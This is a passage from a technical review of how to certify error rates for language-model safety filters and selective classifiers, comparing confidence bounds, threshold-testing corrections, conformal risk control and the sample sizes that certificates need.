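*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) measured how the choice of bound affects the answered share. On NyayaBench v2, a small benchmark, the certified answered share at a 10% error target was 3.4% with the Hoeffding bound and 18.5% with both Clopper–Pearson and betting. At a 20% target, it was 14.4% with Hoeffding, 32.9% with Clopper–Pearson and 41.1% with betting. Betting can outperform the exact Clopper–Pearson bound on a particular sample because the betting result also depends on the order of the cases.

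In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset and score, many of them with graded losses. At strict targets, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes did better than empirical Bernstein.

### How large a clean sample must be

The clean-sample figures follow from setting x = 0. The Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and b is at most α when

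n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

For Hoeffding's bound the condition is

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / 2α²,

and for empirical Bernstein, with s = 0, it is

n ≥ 1 + 7 ln(2/δ) / 3α.

The last column of the table comes from an example by Zhou and Wang with 200 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, which leaves 0.1/200 = 0.0005 for each threshold. With α = 10%, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives 7.601/0.1054 = 72.1, which rounds up to 73 cases. The Hoeffding formula gives 380.05. Zhou and Wang report this as 380, but the bound requires 381 cases. A set of 200 calibration cases is therefore too small for Hoeffding's bound even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

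The gap widens as the target α falls, because the number of cases required grows roughly as 1/α with Clopper–Pearson and as 1/α² with Hoeffding. For a selective error of 0.1% with δ = 5%, Clopper–Pearson requires 2,995 error-free cases and Hoeffding about 1.5 million.

Bates and colleagues cap the stake in the betting game at 1, so a clean case multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + α. With α = 0.1, reaching 2,000 units takes 80 clean cases. A stake of 1/(1 − α) would multiply the money by 1/(1 − α) per clean case and reduce the number needed to 73, the same as Clopper–Pearson, but a single error would lose all the money.

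Much of Hoeffding's disadvantage comes from the simple formula. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that Hoeffding's own paper contains a stronger inequality. For a sample with no errors, it gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson requirement. Its upper bounds are 4.2% for 8 errors in 400 and 6.3% for 24 in 600, so it would lead to the same decisions as the exact bound at thresholds 3 and 4.

### Correcting for the number of thresholds

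Each bound fails with probability at most δ at a single threshold, but a search over several thresholds can fail at any of them, so its overall failure probability can exceed δ. For example, suppose the score does not help distinguish errors from correct answers, and the true selective error is just above 5% at every threshold, so any certificate for a 5% target would be false. At three thresholds, the classifier answers 59, 93 and 124 of the calibration cases. With δ = 5%, the Clopper–Pearson test allows no errors at the first threshold, one at the second and two at the third. Each test alone wrongly passes with a probability of just under 5%, but the probability that at least one wrongly passes is 9.3%.

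The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates N and tests each at δ/N. The chance of any false pass is then at most δ, however strongly the tests depend on each other. When δ is small, the correction loosens the bounds only moderately, because they depend on the logarithm of δ. For a 5% target error rate, dividing δ = 5% among 200 thresholds raises the number of error-free cases needed to pass from 59 to 162. A threshold with 8 errors in 400 cases would still pass on a grid of 20 thresholds, where the bound is 4.9%, but not on a grid of 200, where it is 5.7%.

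Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The developer tests each threshold at the full δ, in an order fixed in advance, usually from strict to loose. The developer stops at the first failure and certifies the thresholds that passed. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies both corrections to the calibration of machine-learning models.

The guarantee holds because the grid and its order are fixed in advance, so the first bad threshold, meaning the first whose true selective error is above α, is also fixed, if there are any. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if it passes this first one, which happens with probability at most δ. In the three-threshold example, a false certificate requires 59 clean answers at the first threshold, which has a probability of 4.8%.

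The proof does not require selective error to rise as the threshold loosens. The error can rise or fall, as it did in the ten-prompt example, so a scan may reach a bad threshold with good ones both before and after it. Stopping there misses the later good thresholds but causes no false certification.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified thresholds meet the target error rate simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even by looking at the calibration data again. Developers usually choose the loosest because it lets the classifier answer the largest share of inputs.

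That freedom applies only within one scan. A developer who runs separate scans for two scores and keeps the better result must divide δ between the scans, because the search covered both. *Available Guardrails* certifies J separate units this way, running one scan for each at δ/J. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a scan that divides δ among several starting points, and a more general scheme that reassigns the δ of each threshold that passes to its neighbours.

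### Where a strict-to-loose scan fails

In the made-up run, fixed-sequence testing passes thresholds 1 to 3 and stops at threshold 4, so the filter answers 40% of the calibration prompts. The Bonferroni correction tests each of the five thresholds at the 1% level. It does not certify thresholds 1 and 4, but it certifies threshold 5 with an error bound of 4.9%, so the filter can answer 80% of the prompts. The cluster of 16 errors between thresholds 3 and 4 therefore halves the number of prompts the filter can answer under fixed-sequence testing.

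A scan can also fail at its first step. With α = δ = 5%, a threshold that answers fewer than 59 calibration cases cannot pass the exact test, even if it makes no errors, because 0.95⁵⁸ is still 5.1%. A scan that starts with such a threshold certifies nothing. The strictest thresholds are risky starting points because they answer the fewest cases. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, a scan with a 5% target would stop at its first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the first threshold suppressed no alarms, which makes the Clopper–Pearson bound 100%.

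A single confident error stops a scan that starts with 59 cases. Starting at a threshold that answers 93 cases allows one error, and starting with 124 allows two. The developer can estimate these starting thresholds from the scores of a separate sample, which needs no labels.

Some published procedures drop thresholds that answer very few calibration cases. In an experiment with a 15% target and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues removed thresholds that answered fewer than 25 cases. That minimum is high enough for the exact test, which can pass with 15 cases if none are errors. Kotte's minimum of 20 cases is too low for some of the tests in that work. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, Kotte's version of the Hoeffding bound cannot pass with fewer than 150 cases, so a scan that uses it can succeed only if the strictest threshold it keeps answers at least 150.

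*Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which certifies when a group of medical language models may answer, and *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* both prefer a Bonferroni grid for these reasons. For a filter, the choice depends on what the developer knows in advance. If the score ranks cases well and the first threshold lets the filter answer a few hundred of them, fixed-sequence testing usually lets it answer a larger share, because the test needs no correction for the number of thresholds in the grid. A short Bonferroni grid is safer if errors may cluster among the most confident answers.

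Developers sometimes set thresholds at the calibration scores themselves instead of on a grid fixed beforehand. *Unanimously Wrong* explains that the binomial test must then count only the cases that score strictly above the threshold, because the case whose score defines the threshold is not a random draw from the answered population.

### Earlier versions of the procedure

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early procedure for guaranteeing the error rate of a neural network that can abstain. They sort the m calibration cases by confidence and use binary search to find a threshold, which takes about log₂(m) steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases. At each step they compute the exact binomial bound with δ divided by the number of steps. If the threshold passes, they try a looser one, and otherwise a stricter one.

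The search tests only 13 thresholds, but the calibration labels determine which 13. Each threshold after the first depends on which earlier ones passed, so the search could end at almost any of the 5,000 cases. In their proof sketch, Geifman and El-Yaniv treat each tested threshold as if it had been fixed beforehand. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds the search could reach would fix this, and would loosen the error bound by an amount that again grows only with the logarithm of that number.

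They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with δ = 0.1%. With a target error of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error stayed below the reported bound for all six targets they tried.

The reported bounds appear too low. For the 1% target, the network answered 78.22% of about 5,000 calibration images with an error of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99%, but their equation gives about 1.3% at δ = 0.1% and about 1.5% once δ is divided by 13. The experiment still shows that the network's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors well, but these counts do not support a guarantee of at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence.

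Bates and colleagues developed risk-controlling prediction sets, which bound the average loss of a prediction set with probability 1 − δ. They compute an upper bound on the loss at each threshold and choose the loosest threshold whose bound is below α, provided the bounds at all stricter thresholds are also below α. They do not divide δ among the thresholds, but they assume that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss. The true loss then crosses α at a single point. The procedure can choose a threshold looser than this point only if the upper bound there is below the true loss, which has probability at most δ.

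The joint error and the miss rate satisfy this assumption, because answering or passing more prompts can only add mistakes, but the selective error does not satisfy it. On a finite grid, choosing the loosest threshold that passes along with all stricter ones is the same computation as scanning from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure. The fixed-sequence proof in *Learn then Test* justifies this scan without the assumption, so it can also be used for selective error.

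### A routing gate that scans from loose to strict

The direction of the scan matters in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026). The paper trains a small classifier, called a gate, to send each input to either a simple model or an expensive one before either model runs. The gate makes an error when it sends an input to the simple model and that model does worse than the expensive one by more than a set tolerance. The paper aims to bound the error rate among inputs sent to the simple model. This rate has the same form as selective error.

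Uddin and colleagues compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at the full δ for each threshold, starting with the loosest, and accept the first threshold that passes. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing and conclude that it needs no correction, but fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first failure. Their search continues past failures, so every bad threshold it tests could pass by luck. In the example with thresholds that answer 59, 93 and 124 cases, this search would return a false certificate with probability 9.3% instead of at most 5%, and a finer grid would add more chances of a false pass.

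*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies the same gate to language models, sending each query to either Mixtral-8x7B or the more expensive GPT-4. An error is a query that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 would have answered correctly. Uddin and Bauer state that the loose-to-strict search relies on the error rate not increasing as the threshold gets stricter, and they find that this nearly always holds in their data. That condition is not enough, because the search still fails too often in the three-threshold example, where the error rate is constant and therefore satisfies it.

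On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gate sent 36.7% of test queries to Mixtral with an error rate of 28.0%, against a target of 30%. A threshold tuned on observed error alone sent 59.6%, with an error rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gate sent 90.3% with an error rate of 19.1%, against a target of 20%. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so it cannot show whether the failure probability stays within the stated 10%. Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter alternative, scanning in the other direction as in *Learn then Test*. The proof would then hold with the same labels and bound, but the gate might send fewer queries to the cheaper model.

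## Can the guarantee hold on average, or for one batch of answered cases?

A confidence bound protects an operator against an unlucky calibration set, but it usually lowers the share of cases the classifier answers. Several methods drop that protection and bound the average error instead, either over all future cases or over the answers in one batch. With these methods, the classifier can often answer more cases using the same labels.

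### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average of any loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule takes the loosest t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the largest possible loss on the new case, whose label nobody knows yet. If no threshold passes, the filter abstains on every case.

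Joint error fits this rule directly, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 calibration prompts and α = 5%, the rule allows 49 errors, since (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%. In the previous section's made-up run, the loosest threshold produced 25 errors in 800 answers, so it passes. The correction adds about 0.1 percentage points to the observed error rate here, whereas Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 cases at δ = 5% is 3.9 points.

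The rule also works for the miss rate if the developer calibrates on harmful prompts only. With 100 of these prompts and a target of 1%, it allows no misses among them, so it sets the same "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest harmful score. The loss can also be graded, for example by how much damage a missed prompt could do.

The proof first assumes that we know the new case's loss at every threshold. We could then find the loosest threshold t′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because t′ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at t′ is at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with 1, so its threshold is at least as strict as t′. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α.

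That last step fails if the loss can rise again. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such losses for which the rule's average loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

When the loss meets the rule's conditions, the cases are independent, and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold, the average loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). Because this average is close to the target, the loss from a single calibration set can easily exceed it. Two experiments with a 10% target show how much the loss varies. In one, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that it missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In the other, a model labelled objects in photographs. With 4,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.96%, with a standard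 deviation of 0.52 points. If these results roughly follow a bell curve, 45% to 47% of the splits exceeded the target. Some of the spread comes from the small test sets, which had 781 and 1,000 images.

### Why selective error does not fit

Selective error is a ratio, but a target for it can be rewritten as a limit on an average loss. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0, then the selective error is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most zero. However, the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, because abstaining on a case that the filter would have got right raises that case's loss from −α to 0.

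Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a general repair, which replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. Here that makes the rule abstain on everything, because right answers now count 0 instead of −α and nothing offsets the errors or the correction term. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a second repair that smooths only the average curve, which is less conservative but has a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses stability, a bound on how far a fitted parameter moves when one of n + 1 cases is removed. With a quadratic penalty on the parameter, that movement shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1). An answering threshold has no such penalty, and one error among the most confident cases can move it a long way.

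Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC* (for "linear expectation constraints"), use the rewritten loss without a repair. They choose the loosest threshold at which the calibration set satisfies

errors − α × answers ≤ −1.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that a new answer is then wrong with probability at most α, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. This fails if the score is pure noise, for example if α = 10% and the classifier is wrong on 20% of cases whatever the score. The condition holds if the ten most confident calibration cases contain no error, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The filter then answers some new cases, and 20% of those answers are wrong. The proof wrongly treats a threshold computed from the n calibration cases as if it depended in the same way on all n + 1 cases, including the new one.

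No small correction to the formula would help. Any pattern of calibration labels, even a thousand right answers in a row, has some chance of arising when the score is noise and the error rate is 20%. A rule that answers after seeing such a pattern will therefore sometimes answer in the noise case, and its error rate given that it answers will be 20%. So no rule can keep this average below 10% for every distribution unless it never answers. A certificate avoids this problem because it is allowed to fail with probability δ. Bai and Jin make the milder claim that such criteria can be difficult to control in finite samples without a model.

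LEC nevertheless came close to its targets in experiments, where the scores were informative and the calibration sets contained thousands of questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the target was for at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, and the language model OpenChat-3.5 averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits. At the same target, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20.3% of the questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B 33.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 50.7%.

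The same experiments give an idea of how many more correct answers are discarded with a confidence bound. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, LEC kept 48.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers at the 5% target, and a Clopper–Pearson bound kept 39.1%. At the 10% target, they kept 88.5% and 83.3%, respectively.

### Selecting first and calibrating second

Wang and colleagues also linked two models, with the second receiving the questions on which the first was too uncertain. When they calibrated each model separately, the combined system missed its target, probably because the second model was calibrated on all kinds of questions but received mostly hard ones in use.

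The selection problem is that choosing which prompts to answer can break exchangeability. Suppose a filter answers a new prompt only if its confidence score is higher than those of all 100 calibration prompts. Every new prompt it answers then ranks first among the 101, so it is not exchangeable with the others. If the filter instead pools the 101 scores and selects the 30 prompts with the highest scores, a new prompt that is selected is equally likely to hold any of the 30 places. Xu and colleagues base their first method, SCRC-T, on this observation, and it handles each new case in two steps.

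1. Pool the new case's confidence score with the n calibration scores, and set a first threshold that at least a chosen share ξ of the n + 1 cases pass.
2. If the new case passes, apply conformal risk control to the calibration cases that also passed. This sets a second threshold, which decides how many labels go into the prediction set.

If all the cases are exchangeable, the method answers with probability at least ξ, and the average loss among answered cases is at most α. This does not conflict with the noise example, because the first step ignores the labels and the second can always lower the loss by adding labels to the set.

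The freedom to enlarge a set is of limited use to a safety filter. With only the labels "benign" and "harmful", the filter can enlarge a set only by including both, which amounts to another form of abstention. The guarantee therefore does not bound the error of the remaining single-label verdicts, and neither does set coverage.

The printed formula for the second threshold also appears to round the wrong way. With 100 accepted calibration cases and α = 10%, it allows 10 prediction sets to omit the true label, which gives an average error of up to 11/101, or 10.9%. Conformal risk control's own rule allows only 9 such sets.

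The second method, SCRC-I, computes its thresholds only once. It assumes independent cases and finite grids of thresholds. It computes a lower confidence bound on the answered share and an upper confidence bound on the joint loss, and requires the upper bound to be at most α times the lower bound. The resulting certificate holds with probability 1 − δ but requires many calibration prompts. The method certifies nothing at a 5% target when applied to single verdicts in the made-up run, with five thresholds, δ = 5% and an answered share of 80%. It would need 2,036 calibration prompts without an error, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction needs 90 answered prompts without an error.

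This drawback is hard to see with larger calibration sets. On CIFAR-10, SCRC-I had an average loss of 9.6% among accepted images, with 10,000 calibration images, a target answered share of 70%, α = 10% and δ = 5%. Its prediction sets held an average of 2.45 of the ten labels. On retinal photographs that clinicians had graded into five levels of disease, the loss was 9.35% and the sets held an average of 2.57 labels. Xu and colleagues report nearly identical results for SCRC-T.

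### The false discovery rate

A system that can wait for a batch of cases can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the cases it accepts in the batch. If it accepts none, the share counts as zero.

Bai and Jin describe how conformal selection, a method due to Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, controls this rate. Each new case gets a p-value,

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers at least as confident) / (n + 1).

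The probability that an answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Accepting every case with p ≤ α therefore keeps the joint error, the probability that a case is both accepted and answered wrongly, at or below α. For a single case, this rule gives the same decisions as conformal risk control.

The system uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to bound the false discovery rate in a batch of m cases. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the first k cases. Suppose a batch of 100 prompts has the same mix of scores as the made-up run. If 25 wrong calibration answers are at least as confident as the answer to the 80th most confident prompt, that prompt's p-value is 26/1001, or 2.6%. The limit αk/m is 5% × 80/100 = 4%, so the system accepts at least 80 prompts.

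In a batch of one, the share of errors is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate equals the joint error. An operator who must respond to each prompt as it arrives therefore gains nothing from the batch method. In small batches, the false discovery rate can also be lower than the error rate among accepted answers. With the noise score and a 20% error rate, the procedure can meet a 10% target by accepting nothing in half the batches, even though 20% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

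A p-value works for answers that are either right or wrong. For graded losses, Bai and Jin replace it with an e-value, a non-negative number E for which the average of LE is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss of the new case. A large E is evidence that the loss is small. If the system accepts a case only when E ≥ 1/α, the loss it incurs is at most αLE, which averages at most α. In a batch of m cases, the system finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least m/(αk), and accepts those k cases. The average loss per accepted case is then at most α.

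E is n + 1 divided by the sum of the new case's loss and the total loss of the calibration cases that pass a provisional cut-off. Since the new case's loss is unknown, E is set to the smallest value this ratio takes over all possible values of that loss. If the cut-off stays at the loosest threshold of the made-up run, E is 1001/26, or 38.5, which is more than the 25 required for the 80 prompts.

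The proof requires exchangeable data but not an accurate score. A poor score only makes the system accept fewer cases. The best way to rank cases depends on the target. For joint error, the system should rank them by expected loss, or by expected loss per unit of value when some answers are worth more than others. For the batch guarantee, it should first subtract α from the expected loss.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "false discovery rate", but it proves a different guarantee, a certificate with failure probability δ. It scans thresholds from strict to loose with a Clopper–Pearson bound, as in the previous section. As printed, the rule sets no minimum number of answers for the strictest threshold, so the scan would stop at its first step. The paper reports that COIN kept more correct answers than a version of conformal selection for language models. That version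 must also compare every new answer with the whole calibration set.

### One calibration and a year of traffic

Suppose an operator calibrates on the 1,000 prompts of the made-up run, with α = δ = 5%, and then filters a million prompts over a year.

| Method | Threshold | Answered share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 5 | 80% | On average, at most 5% of all prompts get a wrong verdict |
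| Conformal selection, batches of 100 | changes with each batch | about 80% | On average, at most 5% of a batch's answers are wrong |
| LEC | 5 | 80% | None, since the theorem fails |
| SCRC-I | none | 0% | Nothing certified |
| Certificate, fixed sequence | 3 | 40% | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of answers are wrong |
| Certificate, Bonferroni | 5 | 80% | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of answers are wrong |

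A year of traffic averages out the random variation in the new cases, but not in the calibration set, because the operator draws that set only once.

If a finer grid lets conformal risk control loosen the threshold until it has used all 49 permitted errors, the true joint error at that threshold averages 5% across calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% for 48% of the sets and 6.2% for 5% of them. An operator with a set in that last group would give more than 62,000 wrong verdicts in the year instead of 50,000, and could not tell from the calibration data.

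The batch method has the same weakness if all 10,000 batches use the same calibration set. It also makes some users wait for a verdict until 100 prompts have arrived.

An average guarantee suits a company that calibrates separate filters for several hundred customers, because the lucky and unlucky calibration sets largely cancel out. It also suits a team that screens training data in large batches and labels a fresh calibration set for each. A certificate is better for a single filter in front of a public chatbot. It has a 5% chance of failing, but otherwise the bound holds for the whole year as long as the traffic stays the same. In this example, the Bonferroni certificate also answers as many prompts as the methods with an average guarantee.

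All of these guarantees also average over kinds of prompt. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) studies a conformal filter that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The filtered answers were much more likely to contain errors when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. The paper shows how to make the guarantee hold within each group, such as a medical topic, that the developer names in advance. For a safety filter, the groups could be languages or types of harm, but each would need enough labelled cases of its own.

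## When is no useful guarantee available?

A filter that abstains on every prompt never gives a wrong verdict, so it meets any limit on errors, but it is useless because reviewers must handle all the traffic. The procedures in the last two sections fall back on this filter when no threshold passes, which is why their guarantees can hold for any model and any data. A proof that a certificate is valid therefore does not show that a developer can obtain one. A developer may fail to obtain one because the classifier makes too many errors, because its score does not separate the errors from the right answers, or because the labelled sample is too small for the target or for the number of groups that need separate certificates.

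### The abstention floor

Let μ be the base error, meaning the error rate when the classifier answers every case, and let c be the answered share. If the selective error is at most α, the answered errors make up at most αc of all cases. Every other error must be among the unanswered cases, which make up 1 − c. So

μ ≤ αc + (1 − c),

and rearranging gives

1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte uses this floor to check whether a target is achievable before calibrating. For example, a language model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in news text has an average loss of 0.24, so with a target of 10% it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. If each output is either right or wrong, 240 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. A system that recognised every error could keep all 760 right outputs and 84 of the wrong ones, for a selective error just under 10%, but would have to drop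 the other 156. For a model with 3 billion parameters and a loss of 0.42, the floor is 35.6%.

The floor applies to every method, even when the data distribution is known exactly. A better classifier or a looser target lowers it, but more calibration data does not. If a graded loss never exceeds M, the denominator becomes M − α, because each abstention removes less loss. With M = 0.5, the first example would have a floor of 35%. For joint error, the floor is μ − α, or 14%.

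Because harm is rare, a safety filter's overall error can be tiny, and the floor on selective error is then zero, but the miss rate has a separate floor. If a filter without abstention misses a fraction u of harmful prompts and its blocking threshold stays fixed, the developer must send at least a fraction u − m of harmful prompts to review to reach a miss rate of m. In the earlier example from *Reasoning's Razor*, this minimum was 59% of harmful prompts, or less than 0.06% of traffic at a prevalence of 0.1%. Most of the reviewers' work would come from benign prompts with similar scores, and the number of those prompts depends on how well the score ranks harmful prompts above benign ones.

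### What the score has to do

Suppose a classifier has a base error of 24% and the target is 10%. If its score is noise, the selective error is 24% at every threshold, so no threshold meets the target. If the score instead separates a confident half with 8% errors from a doubtful half with 40%, a threshold between the halves meets the target, but the classifier abstains on 50% of cases. A score that ranked errors perfectly would require abstaining on only 15.6%. If the halves have 12% and 36% errors, the score is still informative, but the error exceeds 10% whether the classifier answers every case or only the confident half.

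Kotte calls the extra abstention caused by imperfect ranking the ordering gap. When every answer is either right or wrong, the minimum abstention is the floor plus this gap. (Graded losses can add a third term, because an output that is only partly wrong uses up an abstention without removing a full unit of loss.)

A stricter threshold can lower accuracy even when the ranking is better overall. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this never happens, which is that accuracy within any band of scores must be no higher than accuracy above that band. The made-up run of 1,000 calibration prompts breaks this condition because its 600 most confident answers contain 24 errors and the next 200 contain only one.

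In Kotte's experiments, the betting bound certified only 80 of 716 settings, or 11%. The settings were 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, each tested at four targets from 5% to 20%. Betting certified 72 of the 88 settings in which the loss varied little, and 8 of the other 628. Only one of the eight datasets had an average variance in the low range. It tests whether a model can extract data into a structured format. The average loss on that dataset was 3.3%, and the models could answer every case, so most of the certificates seem to belong to a task that did not need abstention.

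The abstention floors do not support Kotte's conclusion that the ratio of base error to target sets the difficulty, rather than the bound or the score. At a 10% target, the floor was 78% for NQ Open, a set of factual questions, but only 26% for the humanities questions in MMLU. With a perfect score, the model could have answered 74% of the humanities questions, but the actual scores ranked its outputs poorly. Kotte measured ranking by the probability that a right output scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for noise. The best score, which measures how often ten sampled answers agree, reached 0.67 on the humanities questions, and the others lay between 0.48 and 0.54. Combining several scores improved the ranking only slightly and provided no guarantees beyond those already available with a single score.

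Kotte's minimum of 20 answered cases per threshold may also have caused some of the failures, since the betting test needs at least 49 error-free answers to pass at α = δ = 10%.

Looser targets helped only a little. Even when the target allowed errors in 40% of verdicts, which few operators would want from a safety filter, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for multiple-choice tests.

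### Strict targets and rare harms

With 2,995 answered cases, a developer can certify a selective error of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence only if every answer is correct. Even a very good classifier can fail this test. A classifier with a true error of 0.05%, half the target, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a true error of 0.01% passes 74% of the time. A larger sample allows the test to tolerate a few errors, but the developer needs about 19,400 answered cases for an 80% chance of certifying a classifier with a true error of 0.05%.

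Ordinary traffic supplies answered cases, so the main work is labelling them. A certificate for the miss rate is harder to get because only harmful prompts count towards it. The table shows how many harmful prompts are needed with δ = 5% if the filter misses none of them. It also shows how many randomly chosen prompts the developer would have to label, on average, to find that many if 0.1% of prompts are harmful.

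| Target miss rate | Harmful prompts needed | Random prompts to label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

Certifying several kinds of harm separately multiplies the number of harmful prompts needed. With ten categories and a Bonferroni correction, a 1% target requires 528 harmful prompts in each category, or 5,280 in total, and collecting them takes as long as finding 528 in the rarest category.

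Developers can find harmful prompts faster by labelling only prompts the filter scores high, but this leaves out the harmful prompts with low scores, which are the ones the filter misses. They can also write harmful prompts themselves or take them from a benchmark. The guarantee then covers only prompts from that source, and harmful prompts from real users may differ.

A developer can certify the error rate among passed prompts without any harmful examples, but the certificate proves little unless the target error rate is well below the share of harmful prompts in traffic. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the developer would need 29,956 passed prompts, none of them harmful, to show that a filter lowers that share to 0.01% of the prompts it passes.

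### The chance of obtaining a certificate

*Available Guardrails* uses the term "availability" for the probability that a given threshold passes its test. A developer can compute it before collecting the calibration labels. Let F(k; n, p) be the probability of at most k errors in n answers when the true error rate is p. At failure probability γ, the exact binomial test allows at most e* errors, where e* is the largest whole number for which

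F(e*; n, α) ≤ γ.

If the true selective error is r, then

availability = F(e*; n, r).

For example, with 179 answered cases, α = 10% and γ = 5%, the test allows 11 errors. A classifier with a true error of 5% has an 81% chance of making 11 or fewer errors and so getting a certificate. The developer has to guess r, for instance from a pilot sample, but a bad guess does not invalidate the certificate.

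With J groups, each group has γ = δ/J. For a true error of 5%, a target of 10%, δ = 5% and an availability of 80% in each group, *Available Guardrails* gives these sample sizes.

| Groups | Answered cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

Every group needs its own cases, so the total number required grows quickly with the number of groups, even though the number required per group grows only logarithmically.

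The distance between the true error and the target matters far more. With 50 groups and a 10% target, raising the true error from 5% to 9% raises the requirement from 450 to 13,407 cases per group. A classifier at 9% still meets the target, but the distance has shrunk from five percentage points to one. The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance, so this change alone requires about 25 times as many cases.

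### Two gates and the cost of groups

*Available Guardrails* also measures how much traffic real systems could answer under certificates. One gate determines whether an agent built on the language model Qwen2.5-14B may execute a proposed tool call, such as a request to an external program. Another determines whether to block an online comment that a simple classifier has predicted to be toxic. The table gives the average share of traffic answered over ten splits, with δ = 10%.

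| Gate | Groups | 30% error target | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Tool calls | 4 | 84% | 41% | 9% |
| Comment blocking | 1 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Comment blocking | 5 | 100% | 91% | 85% |

The agent got 83% of its calls right, so its abstention floor at a 10% error target is only about 8%, but the gate abstained on 83% of calls. Weak ranking and a pool of only 753 recorded calls probably explain the abstentions above the floor. The calls were single steps, so the result doesn't cover an agent that carries out a long task.

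The comment gate looks much better, partly because of how the experiment was set up. Toxic comments made up 48.1% of the pool because the experiment included all of them but only a sample of the others. The gate also received only comments that the classifier had predicted to be toxic, and 89% of those predictions were right. If toxic comments were 5% of traffic and the classifier had the same error rate on each class, only about 31% of those predictions would be right. The gate would then have to abstain on at least 65% of them to meet the 10% target.

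Dividing cases into groups can raise the share answered as well as lower it. A gate for film recommendations with a 20% target answered 65% of cases with one threshold and 79% with two groups, because the easier group could use a looser threshold. With 18 groups, it answered 47%.

A developer with too few cases per group can merge groups, but the most convenient mergers may combine categories that users or regulators want to keep apart. In an experiment with requests to a home assistant, banning mergers across 18 named scenarios lowered the answered share by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios then had any certificate. The developer can also divide δ unequally, giving more to groups close to passing. This added 3.8 percentage points to the answered share when the true error rates were known and 1.1 when they were estimated from a small planning sample.

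### Falling back to a larger group

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle questions from groups that are too small for a certificate. The groups form a tree, for example with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom. The system first compares a question's score with the threshold of its smallest group. If that group has no certificate, or the score does not meet the threshold, the system moves up to the next larger group.

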